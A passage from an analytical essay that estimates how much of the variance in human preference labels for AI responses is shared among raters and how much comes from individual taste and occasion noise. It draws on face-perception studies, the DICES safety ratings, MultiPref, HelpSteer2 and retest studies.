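Suppose each rater's latent difference is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A fraction s of this variance comes from the shared component, and the rest comes from the rater's own taste and occasion noise, which are independent of the other rater's. The correlation between the two raters' latent differences is therefore s.

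The raters agree when their latent differences have the same sign. To find how often that happens, picture each pair of responses as a point in a round cloud centred on zero. One straight line through the centre separates the points where the first rater prefers A from those where the first rater prefers B. Another line does the same for the second rater. If the correlation is s, the lines cross at an angle of arccos(s). The raters disagree about the points in the two opposite wedges between the lines. Together these wedges cover arccos(s)/π of the circle, so:

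agreement = 1 − arccos(s)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(s)/π

Solving for s gives:

s = sin(π(agreement − 1/2))

| Agreement between two raters | Shared component (s) | Taste and occasion noise (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 63% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 66.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 81% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Here s is the shared component's portion of the variance behind a single label. It doesn't need squaring, for the same reason that the correlation between two supervisors gave the shared variance directly in the previous section. When raters agree on two-thirds of pairs, the shared component accounts for half of the variance, and when they agree on fewer, the rater and the occasion account for most of it.

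As with scores, dividing 1 − s into taste and occasion noise requires repeated judgments by the same rater.

The formula assumes a normal distribution for convenience and a mean of zero, which is reasonable if the order of the responses is random, because neither position then has an advantage in quality. It also treats all raters as equally consistent, so if some are careful and others careless, it describes neither group. Any bias that raters share, such as a preference for long answers, still counts as part of the shared component in s.

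### How ties, easy pairs and side preferences distort the result

The formula has no place for ties, and the way an analyst handles them can change the answer completely. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's direct comparisons, the published percentages imply that both students chose the same response for about 50% of pairs and opposite responses for 19%. Both called a tie for about 9%, and exactly one did for 22%. These figures give four possible agreement rates:

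| Treatment of ties | Agreement | s |
|---|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 59% | 0.28 |
| A tie becomes a coin toss | 65.5% | 0.47 |
| The analyst drops every pair with a tie | 72.5% | 0.65 |
| A tie matches anything | 81% | 0.83 |

Neither the reported 59% nor the reported 81% belongs in the formula. The 59% comes from a choice among three answers and treats one student's tie and another's slight preference as full disagreement, while the 81% treats them as full agreement. Dropping the ties removes the pairs that the students found hardest. Breaking ties with a coin toss fits the model best, because a tie then means that the latent difference was too small to call. With that method, slightly under half the variance appears to have been shared, but an analyst who saw only the 81% would conclude that the students hardly differed.

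Raters agree more often on easy pairs even when their tastes are just as strong, because those tastes determine fewer of the choices. Suppose taste and occasion noise together contribute a variance of 1 and the shared difference also contributes 1. Then s is 0.5 and raters agree on 67% of pairs. If the developer picks pairs with larger differences in quality, so that the shared difference contributes 4, s rises to 0.8 and agreement to 80%.

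An average agreement rate over easy and hard pairs can be misleading when raters agree more on the easy ones. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), human annotators compared responses from AI systems for caregivers, with ties allowed. Agreement was highest on easier comparisons, such as those between the paper's specially trained system and Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, where kappa was 0.78. If raters agree on 95% of the easy half of a set of pairs and 55% of the hard half, the overall rate is 75% and s is 0.71. Calculated separately, s is 0.99 for the easy half and 0.16 for the hard half.

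A preference for one side can make the estimate of the shared component, s, too high or too low. If two raters ignore the content and each choose the left response 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of pairs shown to both in the same left-right order, and the formula gives an s of 0.25 that has nothing to do with quality. If the left-right order is randomised separately for each rater, the same habit makes raters who do pay attention to content disagree more often, so s comes out too low. An analyst can check for this by showing the same pair to some raters in one order and to others in the reverse order.

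### How the task sets the split

Psychologists who study first impressions have measured, for many tasks, how much of a judgment is shared among raters and how much is personal. They show people photographs of faces and ask how trustworthy, dominant or attractive each one looks. When every rater judges every face at least twice, the psychologists can separate all the components of the rating model.

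Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, combined 698,829 ratings that 6,593 people had given to 3,353 faces. Differences between faces accounted for 6.2% to 70.6% of the variance, and differences in raters' severity for 1.8% to 36.8%, depending on the question. People largely agreed on how typical a face was of its gender. Creativity was at the other extreme, with faces accounting for 6.2% of the variance and severity for 36.8%.

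Most of these people rated each face only once, so the team ran another study in which 211 people rated 50 faces twice. Rater taste accounted for 32% of the variance in judgments of trustworthiness and related traits, and for almost 40% in judgments of dominance and physical strength. For youthfulness and attractiveness, it accounted for 34%, slightly more than the 32% explained by differences between the faces.

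We can recalculate the percentages without severity, as if each rater were comparing two faces. For youthfulness and attractiveness, severity was only about 13% of the variance, so removing it raises the shared component from 32% to 36%. Other face studies report correlations, which ignore severity because it shifts all of a rater's scores equally. The correlation between two raters estimates the shared component. A rater's correlation with their own earlier scores is usually higher, and the difference is taste. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018) reports correlations of 0.79 between raters and 0.87 within a rater for gender, and 0.37 and 0.62 for dominance. Williams and Garrido (2025) give typical values of 0.3 to 0.4 between raters and 0.7 within a rater for social judgments of faces.

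| Judgment | Shared | Taste | Occasion noise | Predicted agreement on two random faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 8% | 13% | 79% |
| Dominance | 37% | 25% | 38% | 62% |
| Youthfulness and attractiveness | 36% | 39% | 24% | 62% |
| Typical social judgment | 30–40% | 30–40% | 30% | 60–63% |

The last column comes from the agreement formula and assumes that people compare two faces by subtracting one face's score from the other's. It shows how little agreement to expect when raters mostly have stable opinions but don't share them.

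Other studies have also found that complex judgments are more personal. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) found that the shared part was larger than the rater's part for simple judgments such as masculinity, and smaller for complex ones such as trustworthiness. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* found that the shared part was also larger for judgments of age and gender from faces. *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a review, puts the faces' contribution to trustworthiness judgments at less than 10% of the meaningful variance, which excludes occasion noise. But it counts severity as part of the rater's contribution, so the faces' share would be larger in a comparison.

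Todorov and colleagues also describe a test of whether the personal part is real. Researchers built a statistical model of each person's judgments and used the models to predict that person's judgments of new faces. A person's own model predicted their judgments of trustworthiness better than other people's models did, but for masculinity it made no difference whose model the researchers used.

The set of faces matters as well as the question. Albohn and colleagues found more shared variance when the photographs were more diverse. Kramer, Ritchie and colleagues (2024) found in *The psychometrics of rating facial attractiveness using different response scales* that taste made up about half of the stable variance, excluding severity, when people rated standardised portraits on a seven-point scale. Taste made up 31% in the team's earlier study, which used varied photographs of unfamiliar celebrities.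 The team attributes the difference mainly to the more uniform portraits. Choosing close pairs of AI responses has the same effect.

The evidence on answer formats is less consistent. In the abstract of the 2023 version of Albohn's paper, yes/no answers had more shared variance than scales with several points, but the abstract of the published version doesn't include this result. Kramer's team compared nine formats, with each person rating 40 faces twice in one format, and found little difference overall. The clearest exception was in the opposite direction to Albohn's 2023 result. Taste made up 62% of the stable variance on a three-point scale, compared with about 50% on most longer ones.

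A yes/no question about one face also differs from a choice between two, because a severe rater says "unattractive" more often. In Kramer and colleagues' yes/no condition, two raters gave the same answer for 66% of faces on average, and a single rater repeated 89% of their own answers. Severity may explain part of the gap between those figures, and it would cancel if people chose between two faces. These studies therefore don't show that switching from scores to comparisons makes raters' judgments more alike.

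The difference between simple and complex judgments plausibly extends to AI responses. Checking whether a date is correct is more like judging a person's age, and deciding whether an answer is tactful is more like judging trustworthiness. The effect of diversity should also extend to AI responses, because larger differences in quality increase the shared variance whatever people are judging. A single figure for the rater's share of preference labels would therefore hide large differences between kinds of prompts and between ways of choosing the pairs.

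The face studies did not measure the rater's share for AI responses, and there are reasons to expect it to differ. Todorov and colleagues report that people need only about a fifth of a second to judge a face's trustworthiness. A rater of AI responses has to read them, and may look up facts or run code. That extra work could make raters agree more, or it could give them more to disagree about.

A study of AI responses could use the same crossed design. Simulations of numerical ratings suggest using at least 60 raters and 30 items. Data from people who rated faces and objects ten times suggest collecting more than two judgments of each item from each rater. With only two, the estimates can be too unstable to show whether shared or personal taste contributes more to the ratings. Sixty raters judging 30 pairs three times would produce 5,400 labels. That is probably a minimum, because a choice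 between two responses carries less information than the numerical ratings used in the simulations.

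## How large the rater's share is in human feedback on AI responses

Nobody appears to have published the ideal study, in which many raters compare the same pairs of AI responses several times. The closest public data are the safety ratings in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at Google asked people whether a chatbot's last reply was safe, and collected 60 to 104 ratings for each of 1,340 conversations. Most annotation projects collect three to five, according to the paper.

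The conversations came in two sets. All 104 raters of the smaller set judged all 350 of its conversations, a fully crossed design. In the larger set of 990 conversations, each rater judged only some, but their assignments overlapped enough for a statistical model to separate a rater's harshness from the quality of the conversations that rater judged.

### The split in safety ratings

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both sets together, which gave them 101,286 judgments by 252 raters in the United States and India. The people who wrote the users' messages had tried to provoke the chatbot. In one example, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user came back. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure.

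The team's simplest model has one term for the conversation and one for the rater. It assumes that each rater forms an underlying impression of how unsafe a conversation is, and answers "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe" depending on where that impression falls between two thresholds:

impression = conversation + rater severity + remainder

An unobserved impression has no natural unit, so the model sets the variance of the remainder to 1 and measures the other terms against it. The published table lists exponentiated standard deviations of 2.439 for conversations and 2.329 for raters, so each variance is the square of the number's logarithm.

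| Component | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | (ln 2.439)² | 0.79 | 32% |
| Rater severity | (ln 2.329)² | 0.71 | 28% |
| Taste and occasion noise | set by the model | 1.00 | 40% |

This split is calculated from Homan and colleagues' table and does not appear in their paper. Their report that conversations and raters together explain 58.8% of the variance supports it, since the calculation gives 60%. Without the logarithms, it would give 92%. Given the uncertainty they report for the raters' spread, severity's share could be between 25% and 33%.

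Raters differed in overall strictness almost as much as the conversations differed in how unsafe they seemed. The model cannot separate taste from occasion noise in the remaining 40% of the variation, so the rater's total share could be from 28% to 68%.

The way the researchers combined answers probably made differences in rater severity look larger than they are. Each rater answered 16 to 24 questions about a conversation, and a single "unsafe" answer made the whole conversation unsafe. If one rater objects to harmless conversations on 1% of questions and another on 5%, each time independently, then with 16 questions the first will call 15% of harmless conversations unsafe and the second 56%. A strict rater has at least 16 chances to object to every conversation, while a real problem in the conversation may concern only one or two of the questions.

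Other choices may have had the opposite effect. Homan's team excluded 31 raters as unreliable, partly by looking for people who disagreed with everyone else unusually often, and this may have removed some real differences along with the careless work. The model also simplifies by using a single severity term, a constant added to all of a rater's scores. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often use a scale in more complicated ways. Some raters use only the ends of the scale, for example, and the model would put part of that effect in the remainder.

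Severity cancels in a preference label, so the split without it is more useful for RLHF. The conversation then accounts for 0.79 out of 1.79, or 44%, and taste and occasion noise account for the other 56%. The agreement formula from the previous section predicts that two of these raters, if asked which of two random conversations was less safe, would have agreed 65% of the time. Two replies to the same prompt usually have more in common than two conversations on different subjects, so the component that raters share would probably be smaller in real preference labels.

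A much smaller crossed study shows how much ratings can vary with the rater's taste. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight AI models summarise the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, and these differences in severity accounted for 29% of the variance. Another 23% came from raters disagreeing about particular sentences. The sentences themselves accounted for only 7%, and 33% was residual.

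The three raters also disagreed about length. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and made no clear difference to the third. Other things being equal, the first rater would score a summary with five emojis 1.3 points higher than one with a single emoji, and would still favor it when comparing the two directly. Three people are too few to estimate how much raters in general differ, and emoji summaries offer little to judge besides length, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary chatbot answers.

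### The split in preference labels

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) fit a crossed statistical model to people's choices between stories by reasoning models and stories by the corresponding base models. The analysis estimated how much votes varied from rater to rater and from one pair of stories to another. Votes varied more between raters than between pairs in 12 of the 18 combinations of model matchup and quality being judged. For overall preference, only 3% of the variance in votes lay between pairs.

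Severity cannot explain this, because raters were choosing between two stories. The rater term reflects taste, specifically a person's general tendency to prefer the reasoning model's stories. But the pair term does not contain the whole shared component. If every rater preferred the reasoning model in every pair, nothing would vary between pairs, and the consensus would appear in the statistical model's intercept, which is the average preference for one side. The estimated variance between pairs was also exactly zero in six of the 18 fits, which can happen when there is too little data to measure a small variance. The study is good evidence that raters had different tastes in stories, but it doesn't measure the size of the shared component.

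Agreement between raters can be used to estimate the rater's share, under the assumptions set out in the previous section. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If few of those judgments were ties, the shared component was about 66% of the variance behind a label, which is high compared with more recent data.

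Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs, choosing the better response and marking it as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the two responses' scores as the preference.

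For both datasets, the team calculated a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. When two raters give each answer as often as each other, this kappa equals the correlation between their answers, so it can estimate the shared component without using the agreement rate. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Coarse answer scales tend to lower correlations, so the true shares may be slightly higher. In MultiPref, some of the disagreement may also come from the makeup of the rater pool, which was half crowdworkers and half experts.

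In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a paper on guiding language models' reasoning, people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two raters agreed 56% of the time. The published chance-corrected agreement is 0.118, almost exactly what 56% agreement would give if both options were equally popular, so ties do not seem to be a problem here. The formula gives a shared component of only 19%.

Raters in this study did not agree more often on pairs that should have been easier to judge. The researchers grouped the pairs by how far apart an AI judge had placed the two arguments. Raters agreed on 58% of the pairs with small gaps, 52% of those with medium gaps and 58% of those with large gaps. The gaps may not have matched the differences in how persuasive people found the arguments.

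| Data | What raters judged | Reported agreement | Shared component | Taste and occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | Overall quality | 73% | 66% | 34% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev's students | Overall preference | 65.5%, with ties as coin tosses | 47% | 53% |
| Homan and colleagues, without severity | Safety | From the variance split | 44% | 56% |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Kappa of 0.39 | 39% | 61% |
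| MultiPref | Overall preference | Kappa of 0.27 | 27% | 73% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness | 56% | 19% | 81% |

In every row but the first, the rater and the occasion account for more than half of the variance behind a single label. Job appraisals give a similar result. Hoffman's team estimated that raters of the same manager share 32% of the variance, or about 41% once severity is removed, which leaves 59% unshared. Raters of AI responses all read the same text, yet the figures do not show them agreeing more than supervisors do. This is probably because two answers to one prompt are often closer in quality than two employees are, which would cancel out the advantage of having the same evidence.

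The table mixes different tasks, rater pools and ways of measuring agreement, so small differences between its rows mean little. A good part of the last column may also be occasion noise rather than taste. In a small test described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same response only 68% of the time.

Several published rates cannot go into the formula, although they look comparable to these. *Peering Through Preferences* reports human agreement of 62.7% on 500 comparisons, but this is the agreement between a fourth rater and the majority of three others, with half a point given when only the rater or only the majority calls a tie. Two individuals would probably have agreed less often, because a majority is steadier than a single person.

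In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items, two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%, so two raters picked at random gave the same label 57% of the time. The paper calls this a high level of consistency because random guessing would make all three agree on only 6% of items. But chance is a low standard, and two raters still disagreed 43% of the time.

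When ties are allowed, raters also disagree because some call them more readily than others. Among the image experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one never called a tie and another called one in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts who called more ties agreed less with the group.

### What raters disagree about

In one MultiPref prompt, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed considerations in 356 words, ending with personal preference. The other reached much the same conclusion in 53 words. Some raters preferred the long answer and others the short one, although neither was wrong.

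Zhang, Wang and colleagues call a case like this a diverging preference. Their definition requires raters to disagree about which response is better, and excludes pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The team read samples of them and sorted the causes, often assigning several to one pair. The most common ones were:

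| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Refusals were another common cause of disagreement in MultiPref. Raters disagreed about whether the model should have refused a request and about which of two refusals was better. Both responses were refusals of some kind in 20% of the MultiPref sample and in none of the HelpSteer2 sample.

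The team concludes that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or how to interpret an unclear prompt. This fits the idea that taste matters most when two responses differ in style. It also helps explain why developers can't remove disagreement just by hiring more careful raters.

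But the researchers inferred these causes from the responses. If two answers differ greatly in length and the raters disagree, length is a plausible reason, but a rater who chose the long answer might choose the short one another day. The three researchers who sorted the pairs also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The study shows which features people disagree about, but because nobody asked the raters to judge again, it doesn't show how much of that disagreement is stable.

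Even when a response contains an error, raters can disagree in a way that looks like a difference in taste. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an efficient algorithm for a problem in number theory. The two answers named different well-known algorithms, neither of which solves that problem. A rater who didn't know the mathematics would have had to judge on other grounds, such as how confident the explanation sounded.

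### How much demographics explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) tested whether age, gender, race or politics explains the large differences between raters. They used ten sets of ratings of text, mostly social media posts, which raters had judged for qualities such as toxicity, offensiveness, politeness and irony. They predicted the ratings from what they knew about the raters, while allowing each text its own average rating.

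They report that these characteristics explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance, though their table also includes one dataset at 0.5%. The texts explained up to about 70%, and another 25% to 70% was due to neither, depending on the dataset. For comparison, they ran a similar analysis of votes in the 2012 US presidential election, where demographics, attitudes and media habits explained 72% of the variance.

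The study doesn't show that individual differences hardly matter in annotation. Its model measures whether some groups give higher ratings than others on average across all texts, which is the part of rater severity that members of a group share. Suppose older raters find swearing offensive and younger raters find stereotypes offensive. If the two kinds of text are equally common, both groups may have the same average rating, and the model will then show no effect of age even though the groups disagree about nearly every text.

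Averages of this kind would also cancel out when a rater compares two responses. This model leaves out the demographic effects that matter for preference labels, which are those where a group's reaction depends on the content. In Homan's data, for example, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters saw a problem in the lynching conversation. In Homan's model, an Indigenous rater's estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe also rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme. For White raters, the difference was 11 percentage points. The estimate for Indigenous raters is uncertain because the data include only ten of them.

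Homan and colleagues emphasise such combinations of demographic factors. In one of their models, race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together explain 28% of the variance. This may seem to contradict Hu and Collier's results, but the phase partly describes which conversations people saw. If demographics explained much of why some raters are stricter, adding them should also have reduced the remaining differences between raters. Instead, the published spread of those differences rose from 2.33 to 2.46. It fell to 2.25, a reduction in variance of about 8%, when the team also let the effect of race vary with gender, age, education and phase. The comparison is rough because 44 raters had not reported their race, and the models with demographics may have left them out.

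Demographic effects can also look stronger than they are. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyses POPQUORN, the source of two of Hu and Collier's ten sets of ratings. The original analysis found several significant demographic effects, but all of them disappeared when the new analysis gave each rater their own average. The original model had treated all of a person's ratings as independent evidence about that person's group, so ten harsh ratings from one older man would count almost like harsh ratings from ten older men.

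More detailed information about raters explains more of the variation in their ratings. In *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025), 291 people in Britain rated how strongly news posts on Facebook aroused their emotions. The posts alone explained 13.1% of the variance. Including each person's average rating raised this to 31.7%, so differences in severity, meaning how high or low people rated on average, accounted for about 19 percentage points. The researchers also had 47 facts about each person, including personality, trust in different media and emotional habits. These explained 15.2% of the variance, or about four-fifths of the differences in severity. Some of this is overfitting, since 47 random facts about 291 people would explain roughly a sixth of those differences by chance.

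Even with each person's average in the model, 68% of the variance in *iNews* remained unexplained. This unexplained variance includes both noise and whatever was particular to one person's reaction to one post. Recruiting a demographically balanced group of raters gives a developer a fairer mix of average opinions, but it doesn't measure or remove individual taste.

### Why direct estimates are scarce

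Even without separating taste from occasion noise, we can estimate the rater's share of preference labels only if several people judge the same pair, each person judges many pairs, and the dataset records who gave each label. Few public datasets meet all three conditions.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Does it identify raters? | What an analyst can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data | 1 | No | Neither agreement nor individual taste |
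| PRISM | 1 | Yes | A rater's general tendencies |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | Not in the main release | Agreement |
| MultiPref | 4 | Yes | Agreement and taste for kinds of response |
| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes | Agreement and taste for kinds of response |
| DICES, smaller set | 104 | Yes | Severity, but for safety ratings |

In PRISM, each participant had their own conversations, so no two people judged the same responses. An analyst can see that one participant usually chose longer answers, but cannot tell how another participant would have judged those responses.

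The main version of HelpSteer2 contains averaged scores and no rater identities, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) found when it tried to use the dataset to study disagreement. The developers also removed the examples on which raters disagreed most, so an agreement rate from this version would have been too high. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual scores, including those for the removed examples.

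MultiPref is more promising. It records which rater made each comparison, and *ResponseRank* (2025) used this information to group comparisons by rater. With four raters per pair, an analyst could estimate the shared component and test whether particular people consistently favour, say, longer answers. The analyst still couldn't separate a rater's liking for one specific response from occasion noise.

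For its collective alignment dataset, OpenAI had participants rank several responses to prompts about contested values. It has not reported how often participants agreed with each other, but they agreed about 80% of the time with a ranking by GPT-5 Thinking based on the company's rules for model behaviour. If that figure refers to choices between two responses, it sets a lower limit on agreement between participants. Two participants who each match the ranking 80% of the time will both match it in 64% of cases and both contradict it in 4%, so they agree with each other 68% of the time. Agreement would be higher if some pairs of responses were easier to judge than others. A rate of 68% corresponds to a shared component of 54%, more than in most of the datasets above.

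*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, the largest of these resources, collected from 3,603 people in five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Participants picked the best of four responses, so the formula for pairs does not apply directly, but a model with terms for raters and responses could handle these choices. No split between rater and response seems to be available yet for this dataset, MultiPref or OpenAI's data.

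An estimate of the rater's share from Community Alignment would not apply to ordinary preference data, because the team chose the responses to bring out differences in values. They give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, raters cannot express this difference, and their choices will depend on other things.

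Researchers surveyed 15,000 people about responses written to represent different values, and tested 21 AI models on the same prompts. People's choices varied widely within every country, while the models' English answers nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%, and the Community Alignment dataset uses answers produced this way.

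The rater's share in a preference dataset depends on which AI models wrote the responses and on who judged them. The answers in Community Alignment express different values, so its labels would probably reflect the raters' tastes more than the same people's labels on ordinary responses would.

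## How much of the rater's share is stable taste and how much is passing inconsistency

In most preference data examined so far, the rater's taste and occasion noise together account for more than half of the variance in labels. Asking the same rater to judge the same pair again shows how much of that is taste.

### What a second judgment adds

When two raters judge the same pair, their latent differences have only the shared component in common. When one rater judges it twice, the two latent differences also have that rater's taste in common. The agreement formula from the section on comparisons works for repeat judgments too, but here it gives the sum of two components:

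shared + taste = sin(π(repeat agreement − 1/2))

Suppose raters agree with each other on 65% of pairs and with their own earlier choices on 80%:

shared = sin(π × 0.15) = 0.45

shared + taste = sin(π × 0.30) = 0.81

taste = 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36

occasion noise = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

About two-thirds of the rater's share is then taste. A few points of repeat agreement make a large difference to this result. With agreement between raters still at 65%, the split looks like this:

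| Repeat agreement | Shared | Taste | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| 70% | 45% | 13% | 41% |
| 75% | 45% | 25% | 29% |
| 80% | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| 90% | 45% | 50% | 5% |

In the top row, raters agree with themselves no more often than with each other, so they have no tastes of their own.

The delay between the two judgments also affects the result. A rater who sees the pair again after a minute may remember the first choice, which makes noise look like taste. A mood that lasts through both judgments has the same effect. After several months, a real change of mind would look like noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a design that helps with this. Its 1,410 participants compared pairs of kidney patients in up to five sessions, held up to three days apart. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Repeats within a session reveal momentary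 slips, and repeats across sessions also pick up slower changes.

### Retests of people's choices

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the closest to ordinary preference labelling. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. The AI model had used details about the participant's life to write one answer but not the other. Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75, or 68.0%. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time (34 of 46) when they had first called a response much better, but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then used only the clear preferences for their reward model.

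The formula converts 68.0% agreement into a variance share of 0.54 for the shared component and taste together, which leaves 46% as occasion noise. With only 75 comparisons, the usual 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from 57% to 79%, which corresponds to a share between 0.23 and 0.78. This range is too narrow, because it treats the comparisons as independent when they came from only ten people. The true agreement rate may also be somewhat higher than 68%, since a participant who switched to "about the same" apparently counted as inconsistent.

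We can't divide the 0.54 into a shared component and taste, because participants judged answers to their own queries and nobody else judged the same pairs. Borrowing the shared component from another dataset doesn't work well. HelpSteer2's 39% would leave 15% for taste, or anywhere from 0% to 39% across the interval, and InstructGPT's 66% would leave −12%, which is impossible. To separate the two, both agreement rates have to come from the same raters and pairs.

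A rater can have a definite preference and still repeat their choice only 68% of the time, so that rate doesn't mean that a third of the choices were meaningless. Someone who would choose response A on 80% of occasions makes the same choice twice 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A single label from that person has a one-in-five chance of going against their preference.

People seem to be steadier when they judge moral dilemmas. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that participants changed their answers to controversial scenarios about 10–18% of the time on average, with wide variation. They changed more often when they took longer or found the decision harder. If 10–18% is the chance that two answers by one person differ, the formula implies that occasion noise is only about 5–16% of the variance. This conversion is rough because the formula assumes a broad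 range of pairs, not a few selected dilemmas. People may also find it easier to remember a dilemma, or apply a fixed rule to it, than to judge two long chatbot answers the same way twice.

### The argument that some ratings are not preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that some ratings record no preference at all. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were barely related. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues think raters of AI responses sometimes do the same, especially on questions about values. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

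They divide responses into four types and take their examples from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies on a scale up to 100. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model.

| Type | What the rater does | Example and scores | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
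| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing with a claim about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

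Non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 cases, and genuine preferences only 2%. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Genuine preferences should mostly produce similar scores, so this selection probably excludes most of them. As the researchers acknowledge, the 44 cases therefore can't show how common any of the four types is.

The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about them. The scores may instead have been relative. PRISM participants often saw several models' replies side by side, so they may have scored the same greeting higher when the replies beside it were worse.

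### How often one rater's scores conflict

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, they differed by that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%).

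Both figures include differences that a perfectly consistent rater could produce. Nearly all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, the rater scored two different answers to the same question, and one may have been better.

An appendix reports a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs. That rate is about the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, so it probably also reflects differences between the responses. This larger pool seems to be the source of the paper's most striking prevalence figure, that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs.

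The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, so different scores were correct. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. These are the best figures in the paper for how often rewording a prompt changes its rating, although one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

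One of the equivalent pairs used two wordings of a question about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. But the average rating also fell, from 80 to 65, so many raters must have reacted to the wording in the same direction. In the variance split, a reaction that raters share counts as part of the shared component, not as occasion noise.

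All of this evidence comes from scores. A rater's standard may drift between sessions, but that drift cancels when the rater compares two responses, so preference labels could be less inconsistent than these scores.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction, so it would not average out. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

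inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random groups of that rater's scores

Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the rest. Across raters, the ratio and the average harm rating correlated at −0.65. The paper concludes that inconsistent raters are more permissive.

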